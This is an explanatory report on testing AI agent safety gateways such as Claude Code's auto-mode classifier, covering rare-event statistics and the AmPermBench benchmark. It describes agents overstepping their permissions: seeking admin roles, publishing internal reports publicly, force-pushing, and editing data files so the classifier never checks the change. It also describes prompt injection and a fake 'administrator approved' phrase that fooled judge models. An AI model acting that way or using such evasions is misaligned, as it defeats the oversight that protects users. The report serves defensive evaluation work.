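# Validating agent safety gateways when real attacks on them are rare

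## What an agent safety gateway does and what has to be validated

An agent safety gateway is software that sits between an AI agent and the agent's tools. Before each action takes effect, the gateway allows it, blocks it, or escalates it to a person. The agent is a language model running in a loop. The model produces only text, so to take an action, such as running a command or sending a payment, it writes a structured request called a tool call. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there, often for many steps with nobody watching.

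The reason for a checkpoint in this loop is how much an agent can access. *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* (Ableidinger, 2026) points out that a program running on someone's laptop typically inherits that person's access, which often includes the file system, the network and credentials in memory.

The simplest gateways apply fixed rules. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source one from the firm Tuskira. Every request from an agent carries a key and the name of a profile, and the gateway checks whether that profile may use the requested tool. If not, the gateway returns an error, logs the call and does not forward it to the service. If the call is allowed, the gateway fetches the real credential from an encrypted store and attaches it to the request, so the agent never holds it. These rules control which tools an agent may use, but they do not determine whether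 a particular use of a permitted tool is what the user wanted. Some gateways use a second language model to judge that.

Auto mode, the gate in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, works this way. Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). At such rates, many users were probably approving requests without reading them. Auto mode sends the requests to a classifier instead, a separate model that judges actions. By late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

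### One action, from proposal to effect

Anthropic keeps an internal log of things its agents have done wrong. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project, and copies can exist both on a developer's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

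Under auto mode, that command goes to the classifier before it can run, because no standing permission covers it and it does more than read or edit files in the project. In Anthropic's account of this case, the classifier blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Instead of the command's output, the agent receives a refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. It can then ask the user what they meant.

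If the user had named the branches and asked for them to be deleted from the server, the same command could have gone through. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a message describing the exact action clears most kinds of block, but a general request does not. For example, "clean up the repo" does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The correct verdict on a command therefore depends on the conversation, so a test of the gateway has to include both.

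### How auto mode sorts and judges actions

Much of what an agent does never reaches the classifier. Claude Code always allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, and anything the user has approved in advance. It also allows edits to files inside the project directory, because the user can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, and the launching of subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a job. According to Anthropic's current documentation, edits to a list of protected files, such as the scripts that run whenever a user opens a terminal, go to the classifier even inside the project.

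The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers with a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to err towards blocking. It allows most actions. When it flags one, the model reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before it answers. This second stage removes most of the false alarms but also allows a few dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and it removes the results of tool calls because hostile text usually arrives there. Anthropic acknowledges that this limits what the classifier can judge. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

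A separate probe on Anthropic's servers checks files, web pages and command output for attempts to hijack the agent before the agent reads them. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but still lets the content through. To succeed, a planted instruction therefore has to get past the probe, sway the agent, and produce an action that the classifier accepts as something the user wanted.

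Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the human. In March, Claude Code ended the run at that point if there was no human to ask. According to the November documentation, it instead refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

That is one of several changes within eight months. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. The default rules blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch in March but now allow it. Organisations also add their own rules and lists of trusted destinations. A result measured in spring, or at another company, therefore applies to a somewhat different gate, and in a few cases the correct decision has also changed.

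### What counts as an attack

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. One is that the agent is overeager. It understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident that Anthropic reports from its own offices, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control.

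An agent may also misjudge what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It may be hijacked through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output to divert the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release.

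"Attack" here covers all four, although security engineers normally reserve the word for what an adversary does. The gateway has to stop the action in every case, but the cause matters for validation because it affects how well past cases predict future ones. With an overeager or mistaken agent, nobody is trying to defeat the gateway, so past cases are a fair guide. Someone who plants instructions can change the wording until it works, and a misaligned model might hide what it was doing. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because auto mode tells a blocked agent to find another way, and an overeager agent may then happen to try one that the classifier misjudges. Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had concrete examples of those from internal testing.

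### Four ways to fail

Whether a gateway works is too broad a question to test. It splits into four narrower questions, and a gateway can fail on any one of them while doing well on the other three.

Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that reach the check. Suppose a developer has told Claude Code to always allow commands that begin in a certain way, such as those that run the project's tests. The agent then writes a command with that beginning and adds an argument pointing to a script that wipes a directory. Anthropic warns that a narrow permission can let a destructive argument through without review. The classifier was running and might well have flagged the command, and a block would have held, but the command never reached the classifier. An optional setting sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which delays each one.

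Availability is the share of time in which the check is running and its verdict is enforced. A gateway might check every action and catch nearly everything in tests, but be set to let a call proceed if no verdict arrives within two seconds. If the classifier then slows past that limit for twenty minutes, every action in that time goes through. Engineers say that such a gateway fails open. Claude Code's auto mode mostly fails closed, denying an action when no verdict arrives, so an outage interrupts work but doesn't let unchecked actions through. Anthropic's *Error reference*, in a version from May 2026, describes an exception in which a conversation had grown too long for the classifier to process. Claude Code then returned to ordinary permission prompts, which leave the decision to the same people who approve nearly everything.

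Most tests measure detection, the share of dangerous actions that the check flags when it sees them. The miss rate is the share that it sees but does not flag. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then treated something the user said as consent to more than it covered. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change that awaits review, and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Rule-based gateways fail differently. In Tuskira's gateway, according to Pogorelec, a key that its owner has not tied to a profile lets the caller name any profile, so a thief with such a key can get approval even when the gateway applies its rules correctly.

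Response is what happens after the gateway flags something, and a flag alone doesn't stop an attack. Suppose a subagent reads a poisoned web page, and its report carries the attacker's instructions back to the main agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the classifier flags the report, Claude Code still delivers it, with a security warning at the top. This design is defensible because whatever the main agent does next is checked separately. A more familiar case is when the gateway escalates an action to a user who has been approving requests all day and approves this one out of habit.

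If the failures are unrelated, the shares multiply, so a gateway that runs 99% of the time and manages 90% on each of coverage, detection and response stops about 72% of dangerous actions. Testing detection alone would give a figure of 90%. An attacker who can choose the moment or the route would bring the true figure below 72%.

### Why the answers are hard to get

Validating a gateway is difficult because dangerous actions are rare. If they were common, operators could count how many got through. For its March evaluation, Anthropic used 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' work to measure how often auto mode blocks harmless actions, but it had only 52 examples of real overeager actions. That set is small because each example requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. Most companies that install a gateway have far less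 traffic than Anthropic and may have no such examples.

Misses are also harder to notice than wrongly blocked actions, which interrupt someone's work and give that person a reason to complain. A dangerous action that the gateway allows is logged like any other allowed action, and the mistake stays hidden unless someone notices the damage. Anthropic's 52 cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. The prevented incidents that the company published are biased the other way, because they are all successes. A month without known incidents is equally consistent with a gateway that stops every dangerous action and one that lets them through when few are attempted.

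When real attacks are rare, developers can test a gateway on dangerous actions they write themselves. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to smuggle data out, many of them disguised, but auto mode missed a larger share of the dangerous commands that came from overeager agents. Those commands are not disguised, and they look like sensible problem-solving carried one step too far. Dangerous actions that are easy to write in advance tend to be more blatant, and they are run against simulated tools that may not behave like the real ones.

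Calculation, offline tests and observation of live traffic each provide part of the evidence needed to validate a gateway. Four further methods produce evidence from a gateway in service without waiting for a real attack. Operators can send it canary actions, which are harmless, tagged actions with a known correct verdict, and check whether it returns that verdict. In synthetic incident injection, they plant realistic but invented dangerous events in real or recorded traffic and count how many the gateway, or the people behind it, catch. In continuous red-teaming, authorized people or programs repeatedly look for new ways to defeat the gateway. In chaos engineering, operators deliberately break parts of the running system, within limits, to see whether the gateway still behaves as they promised when its own components fail.

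## What the mathematics of rare events allows one to conclude

Suppose a gateway checks 1,000,000 tool calls a day and 10 of them are dangerous, a base rate of one in 100,000. Suppose also that it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and misses 17% of dangerous ones, the share of 52 real overeager actions that Anthropic's classifier let through. The traffic figures are invented, but the difficulty they illustrate does not depend on the exact values.

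On an average day this gateway blocks 8.3 dangerous calls and lets 1.7 through. It also blocks about 4,000 harmless calls, so someone reviewing the blocked calls would read about 480 for each dangerous one.

The log of allowed calls is much harder to search. It grows by about 996,000 entries a day, and a reviewer who picks entries at random must read about 586,000 to find one miss on average. A 95% chance of finding one requires reading about 1.76 million entries, nearly everything the gateway allows in two days, and the reviewer has to recognise the miss on sight. An audit of 5,000 allowed calls has less than a 1% chance of finding a miss. If the gateway caught nothing, that chance would still be only about 5%, so a clean audit does little to distinguish a fairly good gateway from a useless one.

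A figure such as "99.999% of allowed calls were harmless" has the same defect, because a gateway that blocks nothing would also reach it. The gateway in the example reaches 99.9998%.

### False alarms and who pays for them

Security researchers faced this problem in the 1990s with intrusion detection systems, which monitor computer network records for signs of a break-in and alert a security officer. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how useful these systems can be. He developed the argument in a journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

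His example is a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. An intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so he treats ten records as one event. That gives 100,000 events a day, and he assumes that two of them are intrusions. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(intrusion | alarm) = P(intrusion) × detection rate / [P(intrusion) × detection rate + P(no intrusion) × false alarm rate]

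With a perfect detection rate and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, the officer gets two real alarms a day and one false one, so about 66% of alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces that share to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day and reduces it to about 2%. Axelsson expected an officer in that position to stop paying attention. He had no experiments on security staff to support this and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his example allowed.

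The gateway in the first example falls far short of this standard. It wrongly blocks one harmless call in 250, and for half of its blocks to be justified, it could wrongly block only about one in 120,000. But Axelsson's limit depends on how many false alarms the officer will tolerate, and under auto mode most false blocks never reach a person because the agent tries something else. One retry in every 250 calls takes some computing time and adds a delay, which a user may not notice. The designers of such a gate can therefore accept a false block rate that would make an alarm system useless, in order to catch more harmful calls.

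The argument still applies in full wherever a person has to review what the gateway blocks. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. If most of those blocks were mistakes, the user has the same reason to stop reading the prompts as Axelsson's officer has to stop reading alarms. The argument also applies to an engineer who reads the blocked calls to find out what the gateway has been catching.

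Retries also carry a less obvious risk. When the agent really is attempting something dangerous, each retry is another chance for the classifier to miss it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a mathematical study of gates for AI agents, shows that if attempts are independent and the classifier has a miss rate of β, the chance that at least one of H dangerous actions gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. At a miss rate of 17%, at least one of three attempts gets through 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a classifier that rejects one version of an action will tend to reject a similar one.

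Ray also tested whether blocking changes what an agent does next, running 389 simulated tasks containing attacks with and without a gate. With a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With a more permissive gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some attacks therefore succeeded because a block had led the agent to act differently. The strict gate greatly reduced successful attacks, but in a larger run it blocked 78% of all calls, and the agent completed 18% of its tasks instead of 25%. Error rates measured on recorded actions cannot predict these effects, because a recorded agent does not react to being blocked.

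### What a test without misses supports

A tester who plants dangerous actions does not have to search for them. Suppose the tester sends n independent attacks and the gateway stops every one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is common in medicine. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for small trials in which no patient suffers the harm being studied. According to *The First Positive*, the approximation agrees with the exact value to the nearest percentage point once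 n is above 30.

To claim a miss rate under 1%, the tester needs 299 attacks without a miss. A claim of under 0.1% needs about 3,000. If the test plan allows one miss, the 1% claim needs 473 attacks. These numbers apply to each claim separately, so showing a miss rate under 1% for each of ten types of attack takes about 3,000 attacks in total. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for an agent reliability benchmark, uses the same rule and arrives at a few hundred runs without damage for each combination of conditions in which it would claim that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time.

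The 95% confidence level means that a gateway with a miss rate above the bound would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test. The probability that the miss rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what one believed before the test. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which considers when an agent's record justifies letting it act without approval, shows how much the two kinds of estimate can differ. After ten clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 25.9%, while someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of failure on the eleventh run at one in twelve, or 8.3%.

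Using the upper bound as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one gateway stops all 30 attacks in its test and another misses 50 out of 1,000. The upper bounds on their miss rates are 9.5% and about 6%, so a buyer who compares bounds picks the second gateway, even though it is known to miss attacks and the first has not yet missed any. Whether that is the right choice depends on what else the buyer knows about the first gateway. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that conservative bounds can backfire in this way. They recommend stating prior knowledge openly and including it in the calculation.

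A bound that sounds strict can still allow a lot of harm. With 10 dangerous actions a day, a gateway that misses 1% of them lets about 36 through each year.

### Small samples and repeated runs

When a test finds some misses, the miss rate can be bounded both above and below. Anthropic's classifier missed 9 of its 52 real cases, or 17%. The Wilson interval, a standard method, includes every miss rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of cases. For 9 misses in 52 cases, the interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In the example with 10 dangerous actions a day, the gateway might therefore miss between about one and three a day.

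Such a sample is also too small to detect moderate improvements. Suppose a developer changes the classifier, tests it on 52 new cases and finds 5 misses, a little under 10%. A classifier that had not improved would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases.

Testers often try to get more evidence from a small set of attacks by running each one several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose none of 72 attack scenarios succeeds when each is run 10 times. If all 720 runs are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.4%. But if the ten runs of a scenario always agree, there are only 72 independent results, and the bound is about 4%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is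 2.3%.

A test with no successes cannot show which of these applies. Measuring how far repeats agree requires some scenarios in which an attack succeeds at least once, and here every run has the same outcome. The usual remedy fails for the same reason. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) treats runs that share a test case as one cluster and estimates uncertainty by redrawing whole clusters 10,000 times. That works well when some attacks succeed, but if none do, every redrawn sample also has zero successes.

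The choice of what to treat as independent made a large difference in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), which reran solutions written by coding agents to see whether any that had passed would fail under tighter restrictions. None did. For one group of solutions, drawn from 25 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.95% if the solutions are independent and 11.29% if only the tasks are. Thirteen more solutions in the group could not be evaluated, and counting those as failures raises the bound to 27.17%. The number of available tasks also limits how low the bound can go. Even if all 91 tasks of that kind had been usable and none had failed, the bound would have been 3.24%, so repeating runs on those tasks could not have supported a claim that the failure rate was at most 3%.

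Published results do not always contain enough information to calculate a bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared how AI developers report tests in which a model never or almost never succeeded. One OpenAI result is based on repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result is based on a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and a Google report on Gemini allows between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. A "0%" from one cannot be compared directly with a "0%" from another, and a rounded 0% reported without the number of trials may not mean that there were no successes.

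### Months without an incident

Months of operation without a failure are only weak evidence that a gateway will keep working, though its operators will naturally cite them. Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants have studied this kind of evidence closely. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) assume that failures arrive at a constant rate and that the observer begins with no information about that rate. Under these assumptions, a system that has run for a period t₀ without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further period t without failure. A gateway that has run for a month without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting a second month, and only about an 8% chance of lasting another full year.

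On these assumptions, very reliable systems need impractically long tests. Passenger aircraft are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and it takes a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. An observer can start with a stronger belief, based on how the software was built, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar result by a different method. If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, a test of one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a single failure, and a test of 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

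Driverless cars pose a less extreme version of the same problem. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the cars' death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

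A gateway rarely needs such figures, and almost anyone can run the 299 attacks needed for a 1% claim. Quiet operation is hard to use as evidence because hours and calls are the wrong things to count. Littlewood and Strigini note that the suitable measure for a protection system, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, is the probability of failure on demand, since the system matters only when something else has gone wrong. A gateway's miss rate is this kind of measure, so a day on which the agents attempt nothing dangerous adds no evidence about it.

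For a company whose agents make 1,000 calls a day, a base rate of one in 100,000 means one dangerous action every 100 days. Live traffic would take about 82 years to supply the 299 dangerous actions that a tester can plant in an afternoon. Even that assumes somebody notices every miss. What a quiet record of N calls bounds is a product:

base rate × miss rate × share of misses that someone notices < 3/N

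With 30 million calls and no known incident, we can be 95% confident that the product of the base rate of attacks, the gateway's miss rate and the share of misses noticed is below one in 10 million. If the base rate is one in 100,000 and staff notice every miss, the miss rate is under 1%. If staff notice one miss in ten, the bound rises to 10%. If the base rate is one in 10 million, the record is consistent with a gateway that stops nothing. The operator usually knows neither the base rate nor the share of misses noticed, so can't calculate a miss rate from the record. The record does show that visible incidents have been rare, which matters to the operator whatever the reason.

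Human review weakens the inference further. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that if a person has been approving each action and rejecting the bad ones, a clean record is evidence about that person. The operator, however, wants to know what would happen without a human reviewer.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini stood by their main argument but objected to colleagues who had drawn a fixed numerical limit from it, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence one can obtain. Cheap computing had by then made very long simulated tests possible, and they thought the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results could be trusted. The same doubt applies to gateways, because anyone can now generate thousands of attacks to test them.

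### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Directly measuring the rate of a failure that occurs once in a million attempts takes at least a few million runs of the system. Researchers have begun to adapt more efficient methods from physics and engineering to language models. One of them breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might require six steps, each of which happens one time in ten given the one before. A few hundred samples per step then replace many millions of runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a method of this type, with a score that measures how close an input comes to producing the failure. It found that irregularities in the model's internal activity tend to make the estimates too high.

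*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates many partial answers and, while the model is still writing them, regularly shifts effort towards those that look likely to end in the failure, using the model's internal state as a guide. Each partial answer is weighted so that concentrating on the dangerous ones does not inflate the final estimate. In the paper's experiments, this was more efficient than ordinary sampling.

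Another method extrapolates from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates, for each query in a test set, the probability that the model will produce the bad behaviour if asked repeatedly. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows, so the method can use 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 100,000. The forecasts were accurate for several kinds of behaviour but sensitive to the choice of test queries.

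For a gateway whose judge is itself a language model, these techniques could give a much better estimate of how often the classifier would pass a particular dangerous action if it saw the action repeatedly. In auto mode, the first stage answers with a single token, so a developer with access to the model could read the probability of "allow" directly. The second stage writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the developer would need to estimate that probability by sampling. But all these methods estimate failures for a given source of inputs. They can make ten runs of 72 scenarios as informative as ten million runs, but they don't add any new scenarios.

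### When the mix of attacks changes

A single miss rate is an average over different kinds of dangerous action, and gateways do not catch all kinds equally well. In a US military evaluation of intrusion detectors that Axelsson reviewed, the detection rate of the best system ranged from about 20% to 90% depending on the attack. If the shares of the different types are s₁, s₂ and so on, and the gateway's miss rates on them are m₁, m₂ and so on, then:

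overall miss rate = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + s₃m₃ + …

Suppose a gateway misses 17% of overeager actions, 5.7% of attempts to smuggle data out and 0.4% of actions that come from planted instructions. Two hypothetical companies install it. At the first, most of the danger comes from overeager agents. At the second, agents read a lot of untrusted material, and most of the danger comes from planted instructions.

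| Type of dangerous action | Miss rate | Share at first company | Share at second company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager action | 17% | 80% | 20% |
| Smuggling data out | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Planted instructions | 0.4% | 5% | 65% |
| Overall miss rate | | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The gateway is identical in both cases, so the difference between 14.5% and 4.5% comes from the mix of attack types in the test set. A vendor could honestly report either number by choosing the test set. Miss rates for each type are more useful, because a buyer can combine them with an estimate of how common each type is at their company. Without that estimate, the buyer still knows that the overall miss rate is between 0.4% and 17%, provided the three types cover every attack the company faces and the measured rates hold there.

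Neither condition is safe to assume. If 5% of the dangerous actions at the second company belong to a type that nobody has tested, and the gateway misses all of them, its overall miss rate rises from 4.5% to 9.3%. The rates may also not carry over to the second company. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

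### An attacker who adapts

The mixture formula assumes the shares are fixed. This is reasonable for an agent's honest mistakes, at least until someone changes the model or its tasks, but attackers choose the shares themselves. If they learn that one type of attack gets through 17% of the time and another 0.4%, they will use the first, and the overall rate will move towards the highest rate in the table.

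The miss rate in live traffic can be much higher than that entry, because the miss rate for each attack type is also an average. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 wordings of an attack and 10 get through, a miss rate of 1%. The tester could get this result if every wording had a 1% chance on each attempt, or if 990 wordings never worked and 10 always did. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of the ten can use it every time, and the miss rate in live traffic goes to 100% until somebody changes the gateway.

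Even in the first case, an attacker can get through by persisting. If the gateway's true miss rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. By the rule of three, this is also about the number of independent test attacks, all caught, that a tester needs to claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1%.

Ray extends the mathematics to an attacker who may alter what the gate's judge sees, but only up to a fixed amount, such as a set number of added tokens. If a gate's threshold keeps the risk of an unsafe episode below δ on ordinary violations, and the attacker's changes can raise the miss rate by at most η at each of H steps, the risk stays below δ + Hη. But η can be large. When Ray added a 16-token phrase suggesting that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges rose by between 20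 and 60 percentage points. If η is 20 points, the bound passes 100% within five steps and guarantees nothing. That was one phrase, written in advance and not tuned to any of the judges. Trying more phrases can show that η is larger than expected, but the formula requires a value that no permitted change can exceed.

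## Tests with seeded scenarios and mocked integrations

Live traffic contains few dangerous actions, so testers write seeded scenarios, which are test cases with a known dangerous action built in. They usually run these offline against mocked integrations, which simulate the real tools, so that an action the gateway misses does no damage.

### How an offline test works

The tester starts with a task for the agent, such as cancelling an old job on a shared computing cluster, and then adds a danger. This may be a hostile instruction in a document that the agent will read, or a second job with a similar name that belongs to a colleague. The simulated tools are usually small programs that accept the same commands as the real ones, change a record in a file and log what they did. After the run, a scoring program compares the log with a list of what the agent was allowed to do.

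The tester knows the right verdict for each seeded case in advance, so they can count misses directly. The cases also stay the same between runs, so a difference in scores between two versions of a gateway is probably due to the versions themselves. Anthropic used such comparisons to decide what auto mode's classifier should read. The classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose and tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages as well. A ranking like this can be correct even if the cases are somewhat unrealistic, as long as they don't favour one version.

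Testers can also build comparisons that live traffic would almost never supply. Ray made 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same action and instruction text, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it, in the other. A judge that ignores the source would do no better than chance (50%). A 3-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorized version as more dangerous in 56% of pairs, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 97%.

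An offline test can find a broken rule before it affects anyone. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a compiler that turns a company's written policy into fixed rules for tool calls. Before switching on new rules, they replay them over recorded sessions of an agent that had no gateway. In one such replay, a rule for a simulated telephone company had passed every structural check but would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests that the agent made in successful sessions.

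Testers can also run generated cases in large numbers. Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft included uploads of sensitive data, pushes to untrusted code repositories and credentials embedded in web addresses. Auto mode missed 5.7% of them, compared with 17% of the real overeager actions. The classifier's fast first stage missed only 1.8%, so about 39 of the 57 misses were attempts that the first stage had caught and the second stage then released. With 1,000 cases the 95% interval is narrow, roughly 4.4% to 7.3%, but it applies only to attempts like the ones Anthropic generated. Generating more cases would not show how closely they resemble real data theft.

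### AmPermBench

The first independent test of auto mode found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark in which the user's wishes are clear but the exact limits of the request are not. There is no attacker, and the danger is that the agent will act on something that closely resembles what the user meant but isn't.

The benchmark has four system administration tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling cluster jobs, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files (called artifacts). Ji and colleagues wrote 32 prompts for each task, 128 in total, by combining four levels of vagueness, four levels of breadth and two levels of risk. The clearest prompts name the exact job to cancel, while the vaguest are worded more like "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Broad prompts refer to a whole range of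 tickets, and high-risk prompts concern live systems.

Each prompt comes with a list of targets the agent may touch, derived mechanically from the ticket number, owner and environment. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated containers with auto mode on. The run took about six hours and cost $16. The agent attempted 253 state-changing actions, and Claude Opus compared each with the list for its prompt. A person relabelled 50 of the actions and agreed with Opus on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

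| Task | Dangerous actions | Missed | Miss rate | Harmless actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job cancellation | 32 | 17 | 53.1% | 57 | 6 |
| Artifact cleanup | 84 | 78 | 92.9% | 4 | 1 |
| Branch cleanup | 22 | 17 | 77.3% | 10 | 2 |
| Service restart | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | 40 | 13 |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 111 | 22 |

Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), because the classifier never checked some of them and missed most of those it did check. Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were edits to files inside the project directory, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The classifier checked the other 160, which included 64% of the dangerous actions. It missed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions it checked (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 harmless ones (31.9%).

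The gate only slightly raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% to 32.8%. Most of the gain came from service restarts, where the classifier blocked some unauthorized restarts of live systems.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's 17% to a "fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction". Anthropic's sample came from ordinary development work in which an agent happened to overstep, whereas every AmPermBench task puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Without the results of tool calls, the classifier may have no information about who owns a job. It seems to respond instead to the size of an action, since it was more likely to stop a command that deleted many branches than one that deleted a single branch belonging to someone else. The miss rate fell from 94.4% on prompts naming one target to 77.6% on the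 broadest prompts, though part of that drop reflects a different mix of tasks.

Both results can therefore be right, and which is more useful depends on what a company's agents do. AmPermBench may be the better guide for agents that spend much of their time on shared job queues, but its overall miss rate depends on its mix of tasks. Artifact cleanup supplied 84 of the 142 dangerous actions and had the highest miss rate, so giving the four tasks equal weight would lower the overall rate to about 75%.

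Some of the 22 blocks that the benchmark counts as errors may have been what Anthropic intended, because the benchmark and auto mode define permission differently. Under the benchmark's rules, the remark that a job "could use attention" authorizes the agent to cancel it, whereas auto mode requires more than a general request.

### How the simulated tools affected the result

AmPermBench's simulated tools also influenced what the agents did. When an agent could not find the usual command for a task, it often directly edited the file where the simulation listed its jobs or stored objects. The classifier does not check such edits, which account for 49 of the 78 misses in artifact cleanup. Agents found the simulated command more often in job cancellation, which had the lowest miss rate of the four.

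In the simulation, removing a line from that file counted as deleting the object. A company that keeps its data with a cloud storage provider would not normally have such a file in its project directory, and editing a local list would delete nothing. Part of the 36.8% therefore comes from how the test environment stored its data. But some companies describe their servers and data pipelines in project files, and automated software changes the real systems to match. In such a company, an edit can have the same effect as a command, and the gap in coverage is real. AmPermBench shows that agents will make changes by editing files without intending to avoid the gate. How often they would do so elsewhere depends on which commands and files they find there.

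Even with file edits excluded, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it checked. That result is limited to one agent model, one run per prompt and the version of auto mode that Anthropic offered in April 2026. The false block count is also somewhat inflated, because after auto mode blocked a command to restart several services, the agent often tried restarting them one at a time, and each blocked attempt counted again.

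### Scores that do not match what happened

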